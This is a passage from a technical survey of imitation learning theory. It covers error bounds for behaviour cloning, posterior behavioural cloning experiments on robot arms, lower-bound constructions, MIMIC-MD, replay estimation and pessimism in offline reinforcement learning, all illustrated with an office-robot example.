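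The purpose there is to control the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is infinite if the learned policy gives probability zero to anything the expert does. With the penalty, the divergence over an episode is at most of order SAH/N, up to logarithmic factors, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that no method can do much better. Unlike the bound on MIMIC-EMP's suboptimality, this bound grows with the number of actions, because a small divergence requires the whole distribution to be close, not just the return.

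*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on this guarantee for a method that starts from a cloned policy and improves it by interacting with the environment. The bound on the method's final error contains the divergence between the expert and the starting policy, so a starting policy that excluded one of the expert's actions could make the bound useless.

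But the add-one rule is a poor policy to run unmodified. After ten recordings without a cart, the office robot would drive east with probability 11/14 on each of the first four corridor squares. It would reach the desk in four moves only 38% of the time, whereas with plain cloning it always does.

### Why the same noise everywhere has to be tiny

A simpler remedy is to follow the cloned policy most of the time and, with a small probability α, choose an action uniformly at random, whatever state the robot is in. Each of the A actions then has a probability of at least α/A. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this method cannot give good coverage without reducing the return.

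In their example, half of all episodes begin in a state where the expert takes the same action at every step and earns a reward of 1 at the end. A single wrong action loses the reward. With two actions, ten steps and α = 0.1, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The recordings cover this state well, so cloning alone would make no mistakes there, and adding noise can only lower the return.

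The other episodes begin in states of varying rarity, where the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of these states occurs about once in N episodes. In at least 9% of datasets, it appears exactly once, with the worse action, and cloning then never takes the better one. Noise would help in that state, but the same α has to be used in both kinds of episode.

If the noisy policy is to keep the guarantee of plain cloning, which is of order H²S log N/N, then α can be at most 32 times that quantity, and the coverage at most 64/A times it. With more recordings, the designer must therefore add less noise, and finding the actions that the recordings missed takes longer. If α is zero, the cloned policy may never be able to match the expert.

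### Noise in proportion to uncertainty

*Posterior behavioural cloning*, or PostBC, adds noise mainly in states with few demonstrations. With a finite set of states, the policy follows plain cloning with probability 1 − α and a smoothed rule with probability α, where α = 1/max(A, H, ln(HN)). The smoothed rule is the add-one rule, except that it adds somewhat more than one to each count if A is small compared with ln(HN).

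Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality of this mixture has the same order as that of plain cloning, H²S log N/N. The argument resembles the one for the missing mass. Let λ be the sum of the invented counts in a state. If the expert is in the state with probability w, about wN recordings include it, and the invented counts make up a share λ/(wN + λ) of all counts there. The state adds at most about w times that share to the extra mistakes, which is less than λ/N for any w, because common states get little noise and rare states seldom come up. Each mistake can lower the return by up to H, and the small α compensates for the length of the episode.

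"The same order" still allows a noticeable loss on a small problem. For the office robot, α is 1/10, and the mixture drives straight to the desk with probability 92% under the plain add-one rule and 82% under the larger invented counts used in the proof. Cloning does so 100% of the time, because this expert never varies and the noise brings no benefit.

In return, the coverage is about 1/(A + H) for actions that the expert rarely takes, ignoring logarithms. A second theorem shows that no method can keep the cloning guarantee and have coverage much above 1/A. PostBC is therefore close to the best possible when the episode has no more steps than there are actions to choose from. With four actions and a thousand steps, PostBC guarantees coverage of about 1/1,000, while the theorem only rules out coverage much above 1/4.

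### Trials on robots

A robot arm almost never repeats a state, so there are no counts to add one to. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead use disagreement between neural networks. They train 5 to 100 networks, depending on the experiment, each on a random resample of the demonstrations. Where the networks predict different actions for a recorded state, the data leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. They then train the final policy on the original demonstrations, with random noise added to the actions in proportion to the disagreement. This noise applies only to recorded states, so the policy's behaviour in unvisited states still depends on how the network generalises.

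They compared PostBC with plain cloning and with a version that adds the same amount of noise in every state. The tests covered three tasks from the simulator Robomimic (lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut on a peg) and 16 kitchen tasks from another simulator, Libero.

Before any trial and error, PostBC and plain cloning performed about equally, so the extra noise did no harm but didn't noticeably help either. Their success rates differed by less than two percentage points on each Robomimic task, and on Libero they were 23.5% for PostBC and 22.2% for plain cloning.

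The differences appeared in the second stage. One method, best-of-N sampling, runs the policy many times, records which attempts succeed, and uses these records to train a network that scores actions. The robot then draws several actions from its policy at each step and takes the highest-scoring one. The table gives success rates in per cent after 1,000 and 2,000 practice runs.

| Task | Plain cloning | Same noise everywhere | PostBC |
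|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4 / 68.1 | 61.5 / 76.1 | 74.2 / 81.3 |
| Can | 70.3 / 76.9 | 77.9 / 82.4 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Square | 44.8 / 54.4 | 48.1 / 54.2 | 52.4 / 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 33.1 / 36.3 | 43.1 / 47.6 | 55.1 / 63.4 |

PostBC has a clear lead on Libero. On Can, equal noise scored higher after 1,000 runs and slightly lower after 2,000, but both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The three methods are also close on Square after 2,000 runs. Equal noise does better here than the theory might suggest, perhaps because the researchers tried several noise levels and reported the best, though they tuned PostBC too.

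The size of the dataset matters as much as the method. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations low to leave the policies room to improve. When they varied that number on Square, using a different reinforcement learning method, plain cloning and equal noise did as well as PostBC once there were 50 demonstrations. We would expect this from the add-one formula, since the invented counts matter less as the real ones grow.

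A test on a real WidowX arm used ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and gave each policy 100 practice runs. Success rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 attempts with plain cloning, and from 7 to 13 with PostBC. On a second task, picking up a banana, which the demonstrations did not include, success rose from 2 to 10 with plain cloning and from 4 to 16 with PostBC. Twenty attempts are too few to tell whether PostBC was better before practice. No trials on the real arm used the same amount of noise in every state, so these results don't show whether the noise had to vary with the uncertainty.

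A further experiment on Lift tested whether the wider range of actions helped by producing more informative practice runs or by giving the robot better actions to choose from afterwards. When plain cloning did the practice runs and PostBC supplied the actions to choose from, the success rate was 82.7%, about the same as the 81.3% with PostBC in both roles. With the roles reversed, it fell to 29.4%, well below the 68.1% with plain cloning in both. On this task, the benefit came from having better actions to choose from, since the scoring network could pick out a good action if the policy generated one, but plain cloning generated too few.

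## How a missed state becomes lost return

To convert missing mass, which is a probability, into suboptimality, which is an amount of reward, we need to know how much reward a single wrong action can lose. In the worst case, it loses all the reward the expert would still have collected, and the loss then grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ten years later, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this quadratic growth in every environment.

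### From an error rate to a loss

Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let εₜ be the probability that the learned policy would choose a different action from the expert in a state the expert reaches at step t. The error rate, ε, is the average of εₜ over the H steps. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to make ε small, since its training data come from the expert's states.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem limits the suboptimality to εH². (It can't exceed H either, because no step pays more than 1.) To see why, let the expert and the learned policy start in the same state and meet the same chance events. While they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. The probability that they first disagree at step t is at most εₜ, because up to that moment both are in a state that the expert reached. After that, the error rate gives no information about the learned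 policy, which may be somewhere the expert never goes. It may earn nothing in the remaining H − t + 1 steps, while the expert earns up to 1 in each. Adding up the possible losses gives

suboptimality ≤ Σ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ εₜ = εH².

One factor of H is the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other is the reward at stake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, separate the two by writing R for the maximum total reward in an episode, which makes the bound a multiple of εRH. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing before then, R = 1 and the bound grows only in proportion to H.

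The second inequality replaces H − t + 1 with H. The two sides are equal if all the errors happen at the first step, when all H steps remain. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, which is about half of εH². For 20 steps, that is 210ε instead of 400ε.

The office robot shows how loose the bound can be if the ten recordings missed the cart and the fallback rule is "east". A cart appears in one run in twenty, and in those runs the expert disagrees with "east" at two of the ten steps, once to enter the north aisle and once to leave it. The error rate is therefore 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01, so εH² is 1, while the actual suboptimality is 0.2. Using the time of the first error tightens the bound to 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, because the first disagreement comes at the second step, with nine steps left. This is still above 0.2 because it allows for a loss of 9, and the expert earns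 only 4 in those nine steps.

### Inserting the missing mass

A policy that copies a deterministic expert errs only in unvisited states, so εₜ is at most the missing mass at each step, whatever the fallback rule. Since the expected missing mass is at most 4S/(9N), the expected suboptimality is at most

4SH²/(9N),

or H, if that is smaller. The number of actions doesn't appear, because the bound treats every unvisited state as a certain error.

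With 51 states and 20 steps, the formula gives a bound on the loss of about 9,067/N for N recordings. This exceeds 20, the maximum return of an episode, unless there are at least 454 recordings, and bringing it down to 1 takes 9,067. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of recordings needed for the same bound. If the expert's return also doubles, keeping the bound at the same share of that return takes only twice as many recordings.

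These figures are averages over datasets. For a single dataset, the missing-mass bound includes a generous allowance for bad luck, which is also multiplied by H². With 10,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the upper bound on the loss is 6.0, compared with 0.9 for the average.

### Experts who randomise

This argument does not work for an expert who randomises, because the learned policy can differ from the expert even in a state with a hundred recordings. If the expert goes north half the time, the recordings might show 54 moves north out of 100.

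Rajaraman and colleagues first extend the error-rate argument to this case. They measure the disagreement in a state by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the expert and the learned policy give to any set of actions. They then hand control from the expert to the learned policy one step at a time and add up the return lost at each handover. The total is again at most εH², where ε is now the average distance. But observed frequencies approach the true ones slowly. Even with a single state, the distance can be of order √(A/N), which is 0.02 for four actions and 10,000 recordings. Over 20 steps the bound is about 8, even though no state is missing.

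The bound is so weak because it counts every deviation from the expert's action frequencies as a loss, although about as many deviations help as hurt. For example, a task might have one state, one step and two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The expert picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A policy trained on one recording always repeats the recorded action, so it earns 1 for half of all datasets and 0 for the other half, which also averages 0.5. Every trained policy differs from the expert, but the expected suboptimality over datasets is zero.

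Rajaraman and colleagues extend this observation to whole episodes with a *coupling*, which builds two random processes from the same random draws so that they can be compared run by run. Suppose the expert prepares an endless list of actions for each state and time step, drawing each action at random with the expert's usual probabilities. Whenever a recording reaches a state at a given step, the expert takes the next action on the list for that state and step. Recordings made this way have the same distribution as ordinary ones.

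We can define two policies from these lists. One takes the first action on the list in every visited state and chooses uniformly at random elsewhere. The other takes the first action on the list in every state, visited or not. No learner could run the second policy, because the recordings don't reveal the entries for unvisited states, but it is useful for the proof.

Averaged over all possible lists, the second policy earns the same return as the expert. Each first entry is a random draw from the expert's probabilities, and an episode passes through each time step once, so it never uses the same list twice. Averaged over datasets, the first policy earns the same return as MIMIC-EMP, the rule from the previous section that copies the observed frequencies. MIMIC-EMP in effect picks one of the recorded actions at random, which on average earns the same return as taking the first.

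The two policies behave identically until they reach an unvisited state, so the expected suboptimality of MIMIC-EMP is at most H times the probability that the second policy reaches one.

For a deterministic expert, this probability would come from multiplying p, the chance of reaching a state at a given step, by (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that the dataset misses it. Here the two events are not independent, because the second policy takes its actions from the same lists as the recordings. But the chance that both happen can't exceed the smaller of the two, and the smaller is at most ln N/N. If p is below ln N/N, this is immediate, and if p is larger, (1 − p)ᴺ is at most 1/N. Adding over S states and H steps, and multiplying by the H at stake, gives

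expected suboptimality ≤ SH² ln N/N.

The logarithm greatly increases the number of recordings needed. With 51 states and 20 steps, this guarantee requires about 254,000 recordings to bring the loss down to 1, compared with 9,067 for a deterministic expert. Some or all of this difference may come from the method of proof, since the best known lower bound has no logarithm. The guarantee also covers only the average over datasets, and in the example with one state, half of all datasets give a policy that earns nothing.

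### What Ross and Bagnell's example left open

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which losses of this size occur. According to Foster and colleagues, it needs only three states. In it, a particular policy that errs at rate ε loses an amount proportional to εH², so the upper bound on loss at a given error rate cannot be improved in general.

But the example assumes a policy that makes errors and doesn't show that a learner would end up with one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly in this example after a single recording. Similarly, in the office without a cart, a robot that strayed from the corridor at random would lose reward, but a lookup table built from one recording never strays.

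Proving a limit on what anyone can learn from N demonstrations requires an environment where some states are likely to be missing from the demonstrations and an error in one of those states loses the return from the rest of the episode.

### An environment where every error is final

The family of environments from the previous section has both properties. The expert's action gives a reward of 1 and redraws the state, while any other action leads to a bad state that gives no reward and can't be left. The expert always earns a return of H.

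The rest of the construction determines how often the learner meets an unvisited state. The first state and every later one come from the near-worst distribution for missing mass, which has one common state and S − 2 rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1). The right action in each state is drawn separately for every time step, so knowing it at step 3 does not help at step 4.

Averaged over the family, any fallback rule is wrong with probability 1 − 1/A in an unvisited state. The proof then has three steps.

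The expected missing mass is at least (S − 2)/(e(N + 1)) at every step. The probability that the policy meets an unvisited state in the first half of the episode is therefore at least

q = 1 − (1 − (S − 2)/(e(N + 1)))^(H/2).

If it does, a wrong action costs at least about half the episode, so the expected loss over the family is at least

(1 − 1/A) · (H/2) · q.

When N is large, q is close to SH/(2eN), and the loss is of order SH²/N, like the upper bound. This loss is an average over the family, so any given learner must lose at least this much in at least one environment, though the worst environment may differ between learners.

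This argument applies to every fallback rule, including copying the action from the most similar recorded state or using a neural network's output. These methods help when the right actions follow a pattern, but here the right action in each state is drawn independently at random.

### Fifty rare states over twenty steps

This example adds one common state and one permanent bad state to the 50 rare states from earlier, with four actions and 20 steps. After 100 recordings, the expected missing mass is 0.183. The uniform fallback is wrong three times out of four in unvisited states, so its chance of an error is 0.137 per step.

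Because the states are drawn independently at each step, the average chance of surviving t steps without an error is (1 − 0.137)ᵗ. The expected return is the sum of these chances over 20 steps, or 5.96, compared with 20 for the expert. If the policy instead takes a fixed action that is wrong in every unvisited state, the error rate is 0.183 and the expected return is 4.39. The general upper bound on the loss is 91, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 20.

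The next table gives the expected loss for larger datasets, with the probability of each rare state reset to 1/(N + 1) for each dataset. The first column of losses shows the loss that the proof guarantees any learner will incur in some environment of the family.

| Recordings (N) | Lower bound from the proof | Uniform fallback | Always-wrong fallback | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 20 |
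| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 recordings, the losses in every column fall by a factor of about nine or ten, which is the 1/N rate. With 100 recordings, the policy usually fails well before the end of the episode, so the losses are closer to their maximum and follow that rate less closely.

At 10,000 recordings, the upper bound is about three times the loss of the uniform fallback. Roughly half of that difference, on a logarithmic scale, comes from replacing H(H + 1)/2 with H². The rest comes from counting every unvisited state as an error and from rounding up the missing mass.

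The loss also grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With 10,000 recordings, doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 steps raises the uniform fallback's loss from 0.29 to 1.11, a nearly fourfold increase. As a share of the expert's return, the loss rises from 1.4% to 2.8%.

As with the missing mass, the 1/N rate holds only if the environment gets harder as the dataset grows. If the rare states keep their probability of 1/101, the loss with 1,000 recordings is about 0.004 instead of 2.7.

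### What the fallback rule can change

With 100 recordings, the fallback rule "always east" has an expected return of 4.39 if east is wrong in every unvisited state and 20 if east is always right. Its average over the whole family of environments is 5.96, the same as for the uniform fallback. The uniform fallback has an expected return of 5.96 in every environment of the family, which is the best possible guarantee because no learner can average more than that.

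When errors are rare, the expected loss is close to

(missing mass) × (chance that the fallback is wrong) × H(H + 1)/2.

The fallback rule affects only the middle factor, which is 1 − 1/A for the uniform rule. Compared with a fallback that is always wrong, the uniform rule therefore reduces the loss by half with two actions, by a quarter with four and by 1% with a hundred. In this worst case, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so with four actions the uniform rule reduces the loss about as much as collecting a third more recordings would.

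A designer who knows something about the task can choose a fallback that loses much less return. With 10,000 recordings, a fallback that is right nine times out of ten loses 0.04 instead of 0.29. But unless the fallback is always right, or becomes more accurate as N grows, it changes only the constant in front of SH²/N, so the loss still falls only as 1/N and grows with the square of the horizon.

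In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) call the uniform fallback arbitrary, though they add that it gives the best upper bounds. Their proof would give the same bound for any fallback rule, because it counts every state missing from the relevant data as an error.

### Why asking the expert does not help here

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds when the expert advises the learner as it acts. Instead of receiving N recordings, the learner acts in the environment for N episodes, and the expert names the right action in every state the learner reaches. The learner can then follow the advice or try something else.

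The learner would benefit from visiting rare states it hasn't seen, but it has no way to seek them out. If it takes the expert's action, the environment draws the next state at random, as in a recording. If it takes any other action, it spends the rest of the episode in the permanent bad state, where the expert's answers are useless. It therefore learns the most by following the expert at every step, which produces N ordinary recordings.

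The learner would gather much less information if it chose its own actions instead of following the expert. In its first episode, every state is new, and a uniform choice among four actions is right a quarter of the time. It would reach an average of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33, useful states, compared with 20 if it followed the expert.

This is consistent with the success of DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the learner in states that the learner itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the method. Its better guarantee depends on recoverability, the assumption that one wrong action loses only a bounded amount of return if the expert takes over afterwards. Foster and colleagues call this bound μ and give a guarantee for DAgger that grows with μH. Here a wrong first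 action loses the entire return even if the expert takes over at once, so μ equals H and the guarantee again grows with H².

The result is about the worst environment, so an expert's answers may still be useful in the office, where a robot that takes a wrong turn can still reach the desk.

### Several experts with different aims

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use the same environment to study recordings from several experts with different priorities. One driver may care mostly about speed and another about saving energy. Each expert is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The learner has to produce one policy for each expert.

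Training one policy on all the experts' recordings can fail even with unlimited data. If one expert always takes an action that scores 1 for speed and 0 for energy, and another always takes an action with the opposite scores, the combined policy averages 0.5 on each, even though a third action might score 0.83 on both. Training on each expert separately avoids this problem but wastes the recordings of states where the experts agree. The proposed method, MA-BC, therefore shares data between experts except in states where their recorded actions conflict.

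The lower bound uses two experts and three copies of the hard environment. Both experts visit one copy, where the same actions are right for both. Each expert also visits a copy that the other never enters. In all three copies, the right action earns a reward and leads to a newly drawn state, while a wrong action leads to a state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave.

Episodes here have no fixed length. Instead, each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. The data are N individual pairs of state and action, of which Nᵢ come from expert i. For any method that returns one policy per expert, there is an environment where the loss for expert i is at least of order

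C · S_common/(N(1 − γ)²) + S_other/(Nᵢ(1 − γ)²),

up to a ceiling. S_common is the number of states where the experts agree, and S_other is the number of remaining states. C is a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often expert i visits a common state and how often the combined data do. MA-BC has an upper bound of the same form, with a constant of 1/e.

Suppose there are 40 common states and 11 others, each expert supplies 5,000 pairs, and γ is 0.95, for an effective horizon of 20. If both experts visit the common states equally often, C is 1 and the upper bound is 0.91. Training on each expert separately would give a bound of 1.50. If the second expert misses even one common state, C rises to 2 and the first expert's bound is 1.50 again. Another expert's recordings help only to the extent that they cover the states the first expert visits.

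Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also explain that an earlier version of the construction lost one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the learner could make an error in a hard state only once. Drawing a new state after every correct action restored that factor, because the learner then risks an error at every step.

### What the square depends on

The lower bound depends on errors being impossible to undo. If a wrong action earned no reward but still led to a new random state, the loss would be the error rate times H. With 100 recordings, the uniform fallback would lose 2.7 out of 20 instead of 14.0, and with 10,000 it would lose 0.03 instead of 0.29. One factor of H would remain because the policy can err at every step, but each mistake would lose only one reward.

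The worst case also requires that the right action in one state give no information about the right action in another, and even a little shared information can matter. Suppose the right action in a state were the same at every step, and the learner knew this. It could then pool all 2,000 observations from 100 recordings of 20 steps, instead of having only 100 for each step. A state with probability 1/101 would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of being missing. A new worst case would need much rarer states. Foster and colleagues show that for deterministic experts, the guarantee grows with H instead of H² if the policy shares its parameters across time steps.

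Finally, the learner must not know where its actions lead. If it did, it could identify the right action in every state of this environment, because all the other actions lead to the same dead end.

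## Using a model of the environment or extra data

A learner can solve the hard environment from the previous section if it knows the transitions, meaning where each action leads and with what probability. In most environments, however, the transitions alone don't show which actions are best. For example, a floor plan shows the office robot two ways around the cart, but not that the desk is worth reaching. The recordings don't contain rewards, but they do show where the expert goes, so a learner that knows the transitions can work out which actions lead to the same places.

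### Matching where the expert goes

Suppose none of the ten office recordings contains the cart, but the learner knows the floor's layout and how often somebody parks a cart there. It looks for a policy that puts the robot on each square at each step as often as the expert was there. In the recordings, the robot is always at the desk from the fifth step on. When there is a cart, a robot that keeps pushing east never reaches the desk, while one that drives round the cart arrives by the seventh step. The learner chooses to drive round because that matches the recordings better. This reduces its suboptimality from 0.2 to zero, even though no recording shows the detour.

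Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues call this approach *moment matching* in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022). The learner takes many functions of the state and action, compares their averages under its own policy with their averages in the recordings, and picks the policy that minimizes the largest difference. In one of their examples, the expert's action always leads to a random state from a fixed set, and some of these states are missing from the recordings. Cloning has no data on which action to take in the missing states, but moment matching takes the expert's action there too, because that action may lead back to a state in the recordings. The learner needs no separate reward for returning to demonstrated states, because returning improves the match.

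Moment matching can lose return because it also reproduces accidents of the sample. Suppose an episode of 20 steps begins in state A 99% of the time and in state B otherwise. From either state, the expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the robot then stays there, earning 1 per step in A and nothing in B. A second action, available in B, keeps the robot in B for certain. The expert has a 50% chance of being in B at the second step, but in about one in six datasets of 10,000 recordings, the observed share will be 50.5% or more. The closest match is then a policy that always takes the second action when an episode begins in B, which raises its own share to 50.5%. This policy loses 19 × 0.005, or about 0.1, in expected return, even though about a hundred recordings show the expert taking the other action in B. Cloning would learn the expert's action from those recordings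 and lose nothing.

Swamy and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the loss from moment matching can be of order H/√N. The upper bound on that loss, H√(S/N), grows linearly with the horizon, while the bound for cloning, SH²/N, grows quadratically. But ten times as many recordings reduce the moment-matching bound only by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of ten for the cloning bound.

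### MIMIC-MD copies first and matches the rest

Rajaraman and colleagues had already proposed a method that combines the two, called MIMIC-MD (MD stands for "minimum distance"). It copies the expert wherever it can and matches frequencies only in the remaining states. It works in four steps.

1. Shuffle the recordings and split them into two halves.
2. In every state that appears in the first half, copy the expert's action.
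3. In the second half, find the runs that enter a state missing from the first half. For each step, state and action, work out the share of all second-half runs that have entered such a state by then and are now in this state, taking this action.
4. Use the known transitions to compute the same shares for each candidate policy, and choose actions in the remaining states to make the sum of the absolute differences as small as possible.

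The learned policy can lose return only in episodes that enter a state missing from the first half of the demonstrations, and the loss is at most the sum of the differences between the expert's true shares and the policy's. The method needs the second half to estimate the expert's shares, because no run in the first half enters a missing state.

In the office, suppose the cart appears in one of the five runs in the second half and in none in the first. The expert's share of runs with a cart is then 20%, while any policy meets the cart in only 5% of runs. Following the recorded detour is still the closest match. Cloning from all ten recordings would copy the same detour, so MIMIC-MD has no advantage here. If no recording contains the cart, every share in the third step is zero. Since 5% of runs involve a cart under any policy, all policies are equally far from the target, and the robot again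 uses the fallback rule. Matching squares alone solved this case only because it ignored the cart, which let the learner treat the desk as a familiar place.

MIMIC-MD helps most in long tasks where rare states can come up at many different steps. By step t, the expert has entered a missing state with probability of order St/N at most. The second half therefore only has to show how this small part of the expert's behaviour divides among states, and the error in doing so is of order √(S/N) × √(St/N), or S√t/N. Adding this up over H steps gives a bound on the expected suboptimality of order

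SH^(3/2)/N.

Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 2.8 and the cloning bound by 4. Ignoring constants, knowing the transitions reduces the bound by a factor of √H, which is 4.5 for 20 steps and 20 for 400 steps. MIMIC-MD also has a bound of H√(S/N), which is the smaller of the two until N reaches about SH.

The transitions only need to be approximately right. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if errors in them, or an imperfect search for the best match, leave the policy's distance from the target ε above the minimum, the bound increases by about ε. The improvement requires a deterministic expert. For experts who randomise, their best bound with known transitions is SH² log N/N, the same as without known transitions.

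### What a perfect model does not reveal

The 2020 analysis also proved that any learner with known transitions loses at least on the order of SH/N in some environment, which is a factor of √H below MIMIC-MD's guarantee. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) settled how the loss must grow with the horizon. With three or more states and at least 6H recordings, every learner has an environment where it loses on the order of H^(3/2)/N with some fixed probability. With only two states, MIMIC-MD's loss is at most of order H log H/N. The new lower bound doesn't contain S, so it leaves open how the loss must grow with the number of states.

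The main example has four states. At each step, a vehicle on a main road has a one in N chance of being diverted to a junction. There it turns to either a red place or a blue place, which it never leaves. The red place earns 1 per step. The expert always makes the same turn at a given step, but the turn may vary between steps.

With 10,000 recordings and 100 steps, the junction is missing from the data at about 36 of the steps. The learner has an exact model of where red and blue lead, but no data on which one the expert takes at those steps. If the expert's turns are effectively coin flips, about 18 of the 36 are red, give or take 3. The learner can therefore aim for 18 red turns, but it can't determine how often the expert ends up in the red place or which place earns the reward, so an error in either direction can lose return.

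| Steps | Loss if every guess is wrong | Typical error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 2.9 | 0.14 |

Making the horizon four times as long multiplies the first loss by 16 and the second by 8, because they grow as H² and H^(3/2). Matching does better than guessing because the vehicle only has to reach each place as often as the expert does, so a wrong red turn at one step can make up for a wrong blue turn at another. Only the random error in the total remains.

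The loss can be smaller if the expert is known to be optimal for the true reward. If only the red place gives a reward, an optimal expert always turns red, so a single recording of the junction shows which way to turn. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues used this assumption to reduce the loss in the four-state example to about H/N, up to logarithmic factors. With three states and a reward only at the last step, the loss doesn't grow with the horizon. Their method, MIMIC-MIXTURE, finds the policy that reaches a chosen state most often and the one that reaches it least often, and mixes them to match the expert's frequency on average over datasets. The mixture is different for each state, and they left open whether one policy could do this for all states at once, which would bring the loss down to SH/N in general. Without known transitions, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst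 case.

The same paper showed that MIMIC-MD can be computed in practice, at least for small problems. The original version required searching over polynomials of degree H, which is generally infeasible. The later version is a convex program solvable in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

### Making more recordings in a simulator

MIMIC-MD needs a list of states and their transition probabilities. Neither is available for a robot arm with a camera, but its engineers may have a simulator. Swamy and colleagues introduced *replay estimation* for this situation, using the simulator to produce extra recordings. In its simplest form, the learner repeatedly runs the expert's recorded actions in the simulator and stops each run as soon as it enters a state that no recording contains.

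The extra runs reduce random error. In the example with states A and B, 10,000 recordings may show the expert in B 50.5% of the time. A million simulated runs would usually give a share within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, and a learner that matches this share has much less reason to take the wrong action.

Continuous states rarely repeat, so the full method replaces the list of recorded states with a *membership oracle*, a function that gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 according to how reliably the cloned policy would act as the expert does there. The method trains the oracle and a cloned policy on one part of the recordings, then runs the cloned policy in the simulator. At each step, it multiplies the weights of all the states so far. If each weight is 0.9, the product after five states is 0.59. A simulated run through these states then counts with weight 0.59, and a recorded run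 through the same states, taken from the other part of the data, counts with the remaining 0.41. The learner then matches the combined averages.

The method therefore relies mostly on simulated runs where the cloned policy is reliable, and on real recordings after a run has passed through doubtful states. How well this works depends on the oracle's weights. If the oracle gives a high weight to states where cloning makes mistakes, the simulated runs contain those mistakes and the learner matches them as if they were the expert's. If the weights are too low, the method reduces to ordinary moment matching.

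With a finite number of states, replay estimation has a loss of order H^(3/2)/N or H/√N, whichever is smaller, ignoring S and logarithms. Running both cloning and moment matching and keeping the better policy would not achieve this rate, because a task can start with a coin toss that puts the learner in an environment that is hard for cloning or in one that is hard for moment matching. Swamy and colleagues also report that replay estimation significantly improved policies on several simulated control tasks, with datasets of various sizes.

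The size of the reliable region depends on how the expert's actions relate to what the learner observes. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues study experts who choose the action with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner must return a policy and a set of states where that policy is certain to agree with the expert. The probability of falling outside this set corresponds to the missing mass. For two actions and states spread evenly over a sphere, they show that the smallest achievable probability is of order d^(3/2)/N, up to logarithms, compared with d/N for a table of d separate states. Being certain about unrecorded states therefore takes more data, but it lets a finite dataset cover most of a continuous space.

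### How well other recordings cover a task

Without a simulator, the learner may still have other recordings, perhaps from trainees, older policies or robots that explored at random. Their value depends on how well they cover the states that a good policy visits, which the concentrability coefficient measures.

| Recordings | Corridor | Aisle | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good policy's own | 90% | 10% | 1 |
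| Evenly spread | 50% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Mostly corridor | 98% | 2% | 5 |
| Corridor only | 100% | 0% | infinite |

Each ratio divides a state's share under the good policy by its share in the recordings. With "mostly corridor", the ratios are 90/98 and 10/2, so the coefficient is the larger one, 5.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the coefficient over actions as well as states. If the good policy always drives east in the aisle and the "mostly corridor" recordings do so only half the time, the coefficient rises to 10. The paper compares the data only with the optimal policy, whereas much of the earlier work required the ratio to be small for every possible policy. That includes a policy that never leaves the aisle, for which the "mostly corridor" data have a ratio of 50 before counting actions. It is far easier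 to collect data with a low coefficient for one good policy than for every policy.

### Avoiding what the data do not support

Recordings of weak policies are poor examples to copy, so the learner needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones. In *offline reinforcement learning*, each recording also includes the rewards. The learner estimates the return from each action and looks for the best policy, without trying any actions in the environment.

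Picking the action with the highest average reward in the data can fail when some actions are rare. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which the best action always earns 0.5 and each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the data contain 99 tries of the best action and one try of another that happened to earn 1, the other action has the higher average. They prove that this method can cause a sizeable loss however many observations there are, even when more than 90% of them show the best action.

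*Pessimism* corrects this by subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer observations. For an action with n observations, their penalty is

√(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)).

With two actions and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.17 for the action tried 99 times and 1.73 for the action tried once. Their scores are then 0.33 and −0.73, so the learner chooses the first, which is the best action. An action that never appears in the data gets a score of −1.

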